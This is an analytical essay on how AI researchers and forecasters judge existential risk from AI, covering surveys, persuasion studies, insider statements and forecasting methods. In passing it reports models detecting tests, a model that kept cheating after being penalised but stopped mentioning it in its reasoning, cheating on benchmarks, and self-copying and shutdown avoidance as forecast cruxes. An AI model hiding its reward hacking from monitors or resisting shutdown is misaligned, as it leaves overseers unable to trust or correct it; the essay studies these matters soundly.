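Field drew the survey's statements from interviews in which Vael Gates presented the standard arguments about existential risk to around 100 AI experts in 2022 and asked what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections, and turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate. The statements therefore reflect objections that experts actually raised. But people can only report the reasons they are aware of, and some may have formed the opinion first and found the reason later.

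The ratings fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those in the second cluster expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophes.

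The clusters are loose. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many people also held mixed views. Of all respondents, 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both.

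Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of safety research:

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work is hard to check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
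| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

More than half of these experts hardly knew the term "scalable oversight", which names one of the five problems on the 2016 list. They may still have known the problem itself, since anyone who has paid people to label data knows that checking is expensive. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, although only 21 per cent knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well.

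The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than the others with some machine learning methods, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which represent the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. This is weak evidence about the whole profession, because probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements (the averages Field reports for them are all whole numbers divided by seven).

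### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. But scepticism could also be why some people don't know the research, because worried people have more reason to read about the risks and people who find the first article silly are unlikely to look for a second.

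People's choice of job could also produce the pattern. Here are 100 invented researchers:

| | Know the concept | Don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 10, all concerned | None |
| Other researchers | 20, of whom 10 are concerned | 70, of whom 35 are concerned |
| Share concerned | 67% | 50% |

In this example, half of the researchers outside safety research are concerned, whether or not they know the concept. The gap arises only because people who were already concerned went into safety research and learned the concept there. Repeating Field's comparison without the safety researchers would show how much of the real gap this explains.

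An experiment can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. Three of the readings were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy mostly about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is a poor guide to the effect of years spent with a subject.

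A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They were asked how likely AI would be to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if its developers proceeded largely unimpeded.

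The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but the average rose by only about 6 points, because most people did not change their answer. People new to the subject were the most likely to raise theirs:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
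| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This suggests that hearing the case can raise concern, at least briefly. But everyone had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, the speaker was one of the study's two authors, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may also have felt expected to give a higher answer. The sample of experts was small, since the 20 per cent who lowered their estimates were only two people.

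The answers given before the talk are more useful for Field's question. People who already knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who hardly knew them, though one would expect them to be if knowledge were the main cause of concern. However, the audience probably included few people who knew little about the subject and were not worried, since they had the least reason to come.

### Eight weeks of argument

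Sceptics might need much longer than an evening to change their minds. In a study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks on the question. The study followed the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, neither side persuaded the other to change its long-run estimates much.

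For the second study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", the institute recruited 11 people concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The institute chose the 22 because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how common either view is.

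The participants read background material and debated online and in video calls in April and May 2023. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or the world economy at less than 1 per cent of its present size, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
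|---|---|---|
| Median time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

After this work, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said the changes they made had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The institute judged that both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. One reader disagreed in a comment on the summary, pointing out that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

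This is the best evidence against the idea that sceptics are simply uninformed, but it comes from a very small group, most of them forecasters and not AI researchers. Opponents in other fields also find it hard to agree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated.

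### Which questions would change their minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. A question about a dramatic event is not necessarily a crux. The institute's data page gives the example of a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent and would not change that estimate after a cyberattack that killed or injured a hundred people, so asking whether such an attack will happen has no value for that forecaster.

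One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would worry less if several years passed without such a demonstration. But the institute expected that resolving one of its top cruxes would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

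An invented example shows why one answer might settle so little. Suppose a concerned participant thinks a positive finding has a 50 per cent chance, and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent:

| | Estimate now | After a positive finding | After no finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.06% |
| Gap | 19.9 points | 24.5 points | 14.9 points |

A positive finding makes the sceptic's estimate five times as high, but the gap gets wider because the concerned participant's estimate rises too.

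The two groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

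The two groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

### Research background

People's starting assumptions may matter more than any single argument. The sceptics in the institute's study assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of more intelligent animals, such as humans, has often driven others to extinction. This group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps.

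Arguments with many steps call for caution. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are right is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The conclusion can still be true for some other reason, though. The concerned group could also apply the same arithmetic to survival, which they think depends on many things going right.

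Researchers' training may influence which kinds of argument they trust. Field cites a distinction between engineers and philosophers drawn by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper. Engineers tend to start with problems in existing systems, including minor ones that they expect to get worse, whereas philosophers are more willing to reason about very advanced systems and use thought experiments. The 2016 paper largely tried to discuss AI accidents in the engineers' way. In Gates's interviews, machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field, which suggests that this was a sensible choice.

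Researchers with similar backgrounds can still disagree about what AI's successes imply. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) criticises a forecast by Jacob Tsimerman, a fellow mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Tsimerman had predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible and says predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone are no better. He accepts that many of AI's recent proofs are correct but doubts that it can invent new theories or improve itself without human direction.

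### Direct experience of failures

Employees of the leading AI companies see failures that other researchers only read about. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In the post announcing his departure, he said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

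Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, asked Coxon about his reasons. He said that models recognising when someone was testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also cited the summer's cyber incidents and said that models were getting harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to win. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, so his charge of recklessness was partly a prediction about the effects of that pressure.

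Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also called the risk from present models "low", according to *Anthropic researcher believes more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline.

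These two statements are consistent. A steady risk of about 1 per cent a year would add up to 10 per cent over a decade. If today's yearly risk is much lower than 1 per cent, most of the danger Hubinger expects must come from later systems, and his experience of current models is relevant only if those systems resemble them. He knows far more than outsiders about how Claude behaves in tests, but he has no direct experience of superintelligence, and he did not explain how it would kill everyone.

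Some senior researchers say recent results have affected their views. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead to AI improving itself. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 list, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

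These statements are better evidence about what insiders believe than about how many of them changed their minds. Researchers who saw the same incidents and became no more worried had little reason to announce it. Measuring the effect of experience would require questioning the same employees before and after an incident, including those who never speak in public.

### Employer and income

Coxon gave up money by resigning from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares in the company. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

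The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing". Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a product that might overpower humanity sounds impressive. But such warnings would be an odd way to attract customers, and they could backfire badly. Hall also urged investors to stay away from a company with such values, and warnings can lead to laws that limit what companies may sell.

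The writer Philip Ball objects more broadly, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed. A company might prefer to discuss a distant superintelligence rather than the harm its products cause today. Still, the objection fits some staff badly. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, said he had turned down offers from other AI companies because of the power they were accumulating, a concern that has little to do with accidental extinction.

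Employees can also have financial reasons to play down the danger. Their salaries and shares depend on continued development, and a frightening remark may annoy their employer. Coxon said many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press but expressed fear in private, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. If he is right, their public statements understate their worry, but nobody outside those conversations can check his claim.

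Critics have interests as well. Klainerman is defending a profession that AI threatens to change, and he wants an academic consortium to provide mathematicians with AI tools. Safety researchers' careers would lose much of their purpose if the risk turned out to be negligible. News outlets can also favour a cause. Common Dreams, a progressive site, reported the warnings alongside a poll that found support for a pause in AI development, and attributed Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent to him "and other researchers", although he had given it as his personal estimate. A motive is a reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but it doesn't show that their conclusion is false.

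Surveys could show whether income affects opinion, but Field's does not settle the question. Respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The industry figures seem to come from only 14 people, so the difference from academia could easily be chance. Safety researchers differ much more from everyone else, but that could be because worried people choose safety work, because the work makes them worried, or because their income depends on the risk.

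### The views of colleagues

Researchers also learn from the people around them. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study considered whether their own peers would change their minds a highly informative crux. It makes sense to take notice when well-informed colleagues change their minds. But if each person waits for the others, a whole group can keep its view long after the evidence has changed, or change it because of one influential member.

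Workplaces may differ for this reason. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well. That remark also weakens his broader claim about what "the people building AI" believe. He could not tell from his own experience whether Anthropic's staff had convinced one another or had joined because they already agreed.

In either case, their opinions are not independent. Suppose ten inspectors say that a bridge has a hidden crack. Each is twice as likely to report a crack when there is one as when there isn't. Before the inspections, the odds of a crack were 1 to 100. If all ten examined the bridge separately, each report doubles the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability of a crack to about 91 per cent. If one inspector examined the bridge and the other nine just read that inspector's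 report, the odds double only once, and the probability is about 2 per cent.

Most real opinions are somewhere between these extremes. For averages of estimates, statisticians use a formula in which *n* is the number of people and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors:

effective number of independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation *r* between people's errors is 0.3, ten opinions are worth about 2.7 independent ones. More people add very little, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 3.3. In 2026, 1,300 staff of AI companies signed an open letter. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors, but at 0.3 even 1,300 separate risk estimates would be worth only about three independent ones. Signing the letter did not involve giving an estimate. The signatories called on the US government to support international work on tools for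 controlling the pace of automated AI development, and a person could sign without believing that extinction was at all likely.

The same discount applies to sceptics. The nine superforecasters had probably learned similar habits, such as starting from how often comparable events have happened before. If that habit misleads them about a technology without close precedents, all nine could be wrong for the same reason. Asking people for their estimates before they talk to one another removes some of the overlap, but not the part that comes from what they have already read. It would also help to ask what each person has seen first-hand, because two engineers who describe different failures provide more evidence than two who have read the same book.

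## How reliable is expert judgement in a field this young?

Even ten independent opinions are worth little if none of the people who hold them is skilled at the question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of confident experts, while fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular, so that the same signs usually come before the same events, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

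Chess players meet both conditions, because the rules never change and a bad move soon loses them a piece. Stock pickers do not, because prices follow few patterns that anyone can learn. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to skill, since unskilled people can feel just as sure as skilled ones.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Engineers who train language models come fairly close to meeting these conditions for some failures of current systems. An engineer who rewards a model for passing tests can often find out within days whether it has learned to cheat, and will probably see similar cheating in the next project. After a few years of this, the engineer can probably spot the weak points in a new reward better than an outsider.

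AI developers replace their models every few months, and what they learned from one may not be true of the next. Feedback can also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients himself. AI developers can instead hide a problem while trying to fix it. When Baker's team at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An engineer who checked only the written reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had stopped the cheating.

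People can also be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. The staff who ran the hacking tests of 2026 knew their models well, but several were wrong about whether the test environments were closed.

Neither condition holds for an unprecedented catastrophe, because no researcher has had the chance to learn which signs would come first. This gives equal reason to doubt researchers who feel sure that disaster is coming and those who feel sure that it isn't.

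Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also predict things by calculation. Astronomers can work out whether a large asteroid will hit the Earth, although none of them has seen this happen, because the laws of motion have passed many tests on other objects. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what goals a very advanced system would have. Grace and colleagues also note that the people they survey are experts in AI research but not in forecasting it.

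### What studies of past forecasts found

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 specialists over nearly two decades. On average, the specialists did only a little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead.

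Tetlock later found people who do much better. He and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a contest that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and called the best 2 per cent "superforecasters". But most of the contest's questions had answers within about a year, so a superforecaster's record is weak evidence of their skill at predicting what AI will do by 2100.

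In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. That is soon enough to attract attention, but far enough away that nobody will soon hold the forecaster to it. The sample may be skewed, however, because people who expected to wait 200 years had less reason to publish a prediction.

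Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and the two researchers agreed. So their study doesn't show that experts know no more than non-experts.

The latest AI Impacts survey gives a date 18 years ahead, within Armstrong and Sotala's range. But according to Portfolio, respondents in 2016 gave a date 45 years ahead, so the answer has not always been "about 20 years", and the predicted date is now much earlier than it was in 2016.

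### Two dates for almost the same event

AI Impacts' question about high-level machine intelligence covers every task. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
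| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, they could replace surgeons. Both questions are about what is feasible, not what people will choose to adopt, so the two dates should be close together.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering about occupations may have allowed for a war or a ban on research. This could add some years, but 56 seems a lot unless respondents thought a severe setback was very likely.

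The occupation question also comes after several others. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have a difficult case in mind when they reach the main question. The phrase "every task" is more abstract, and some people may think mainly of work done at a computer. This seems the more likely explanation, but AI Impacts would have to vary the order of the questions to test it.

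A comment in the online discussion *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests that high initial costs or legal obstacles could cause a short delay between the two. But legal obstacles would affect adoption, which respondents were told to ignore, and both definitions already require machines to be cheaper than people. These reasons can explain the gap only if many respondents overlooked the instructions.

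AI Impacts has found a clearer framing effect within the task question. It asks half the respondents in which year the chance of the event will reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half how likely the event is within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the 50 per cent date was 17 years away based on answers to the first wording, and 34 years away based on answers to the second. The event and its definition were the same, and AI Impacts had assigned the wordings at random, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference.

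That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The move was still real, because even the later answer of 34 years was earlier than the 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away.

Forecasts from separate surveys can be just as hard to reconcile. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a form of artificial general intelligence that would outperform good professionals at most non-physical work and cost up to five times as much as they do. The median date was 2050, eight years later than AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every task, including physical ones, even though the institute's version should be easier to achieve. Part of the gap may be because the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

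AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median year. Its suggested summary of the 2023 survey is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but it summarises the answers more fairly than any single date.

The direction in which forecasts of artificial general intelligence have moved is easier to trust than the dates they give. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods differ, but the people who use them have all seen the same AI systems come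 out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn on different information.

### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

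In the 2022 persuasion tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' score on this question was (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The specialists scored about 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

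In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute examined four questions about AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Across all the tournament questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate.

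The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists predicted the longest METR time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours:

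| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was a gain of 1.6 hours, compared with the 1.9 hours the experts had expected by the end of the year, and it already exceeded the public's forecast.

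This is one benchmark, and cheating has since made METR's measurements harder to interpret. The panel may also have predicted the right amount of progress but misjudged when METR would publish the results. Still, the error is in the same direction as in the tournament, even though these panellists had four more years of AI progress to learn from.

Panellists have been revising their views. The institute also asks how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Over nine months, the average among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and among experts from 7.86 to 8.06. The changes were modest, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

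There is some evidence of errors in the other direction. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks that AI Impacts had first asked about in 2016. By 2023, researchers expected AI to master 15 of them later than the 2016 respondents had. This suggests the earlier group was too optimistic about those tasks, but the comparison is between two sets of forecasts, not between forecasts and events. The survey also still included tasks that AI may already have mastered.

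### Being wrong about capability and being wrong about harm

A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics has not necessarily underestimated its danger. If a disaster requires a very capable system, the chance of one by a given date is

chance of harm = chance of the capability × chance of harm given the capability

A forecaster might give the capability a 10 per cent chance by 2035 and think it would lead to disaster one time in 50, which puts the overall chance of disaster at 0.2 per cent. If they raise the chance of the capability to 40 per cent because of recent progress, the overall chance rises to 0.8 per cent. But if they have also seen capable systems cause less trouble than they feared, they might decide the capability would lead to disaster only one time in 100, and the overall chance would then be 0.4 per cent.

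Errors in forecasting AI capability matter even less for more distant dates. The sceptics in the institute's eight-week study gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. Raising that to 100 per cent would increase their estimate of existential risk by only about a ninth. They disagreed with the worried group mostly about what would happen after such systems arrived.

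Forecasts about that stage have hardly begun to resolve, and the Brier score is not much help with rare events. Suppose one person gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.1 per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody could score the forecasts. If nothing happens, they score 0.01 and 0.000001. The second person has the better (lower) score, but both thought a quiet period likely, so it multiplies the odds in the second person's favour by only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11.

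The tournament's results don't show whom to trust about harm either. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. This may only mean that skill at short-term forecasting doesn't carry over to very long-term forecasting.

Forecasts of smaller harms could be more informative. Researchers could ask experts how many organisations AI agents will break into during next year's tests, or how many deaths investigators will attribute to a wrong medical prediction. Each expert would soon have a track record. But the answers would depend on companies detecting and reporting incidents, which took months in the case of the Medicare breach.

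### Combining estimates

Officials and journalists usually want a single number, so someone has to combine the estimates. Here is what three common rules do with estimates of 0.1, 1, 10, 25 and 90 per cent:

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.2% | One of the five experts is right, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Median | 10% | The middle expert is the best guide, however far away the others are |
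| Geometric mean of odds | about 7.4% | Each expert's odds deserve equal weight, and very small estimates are as precise as they look |

To use the last rule, an analyst turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). An estimate of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 to 999, and 90 per cent becomes 9 to 1. The analyst multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root, which gives about 0.080. Turning this back into a probability gives 0.080/1.080, or about 7.4 per cent.

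The most worried people pull up the mean, as they do in AI Impacts' surveys. Here one expert's answer of 90 per cent contributes 18 of the 25.2 points. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to the least worried expert. If that expert had said 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, the result would fall from 7.4 to 3.1 per cent, while the mean would barely change. Few people can tell such small probabilities apart. An answer of exactly zero would make the result zero whatever the other four said, and some of AI Impacts' respondents do answer zero.

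The right way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If they hold incompatible theories about AI, averaging over the theories with the mean makes sense. The median is safer if some people answered carelessly or exaggerated to make a point. If they start from similar assumptions but each has seen different evidence, working with odds is more natural, though averaging the odds can still be too cautious because separate pieces of evidence should add up, as they did for the ten bridge inspectors.

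A survey organiser rarely knows which of these situations applies. Publishing all the estimates, or at least the quartiles, lets readers see how much the headline figure depends on the choice of rule.

Adding estimates from language models would not help much. A November 2026 study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. For the human researchers in the 2023 survey, that range was 0 to 70 per cent.

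The models learned from much the same text, which may well have included the survey and its results, so their agreement may not be a real consensus. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of cases. Julian Kauk, who wrote the study, thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates may reflect some information about their own abilities, but his results don't show this. He proposes checking whether the pattern persists in models trained without the published estimates. This check may become harder because language models now help write the forecasting literature. They drafted most of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, under the direction of human researchers who checked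 and revised it.

### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician, developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge uncertainty. He set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and analysts have since used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. It works as follows:

1. The analyst prepares "seed" questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
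2. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low value, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one.
3. The analyst checks the expert's calibration by counting how often the truth falls into each part of the range.
4. The analyst also measures how narrow the ranges are, since a very wide range can be correct without being useful.
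5. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration get a weight of zero.

With 20 seed questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall between an expert's low and high values. If only nine do, the expert is badly overconfident and would probably have no influence on the final result, regardless of reputation. Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies that used the method. In most of them, the weighted combination did better than a simple average on seed questions that had been held back.

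The method could work well for failures of current systems. Shortly before a new model's benchmark results come out, an analyst might ask researchers to give a range for the share of runs that will involve cheating. Comparing the ranges with the results for a dozen such questions would show which researchers' ranges to believe.

For extinction, the seed questions would have to come from another subject, such as benchmark scores. The tournament found no relationship between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk, so weighting by that accuracy would probably leave the combined estimate about the same, but it would make the estimate look better supported than it is.

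Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had run expert elicitations for decades when he published *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He warned that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, and that elicitation is no substitute for research. He also found that experts tend to be overconfident. To counter this, he recommended asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, and then asking the expert to explain how the truth could still fall outside that range.

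Morgan preferred long, carefully prepared interviews. A questionnaire sent to 20,000 researchers reaches many more people but can't question each of them that way. He was also reluctant to combine the answers of experts who had different ideas of how the world works, because the average can hide the disagreement that a decision-maker most needs to know about.

Badly worded questions can mislead a survey's organisers as well as its respondents. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel once asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the organisers first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But a respondent could be certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose that scenario and still think it very unlikely. The organisers corrected their wording after readers pointed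 out the mistake.

### Should anyone give a number?

Some critics think researchers should not put any probability on extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments."

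Khlaaf's objection applies better to the probability of extinction than to the claim that AI will kill everyone within ten years, which will be proved false if anyone is still alive then. Human survival to 2036 would not refute Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, just as one dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain. Weather forecasters can show that it rains on about a tenth of such days, but nobody can test an extinction estimate that way.

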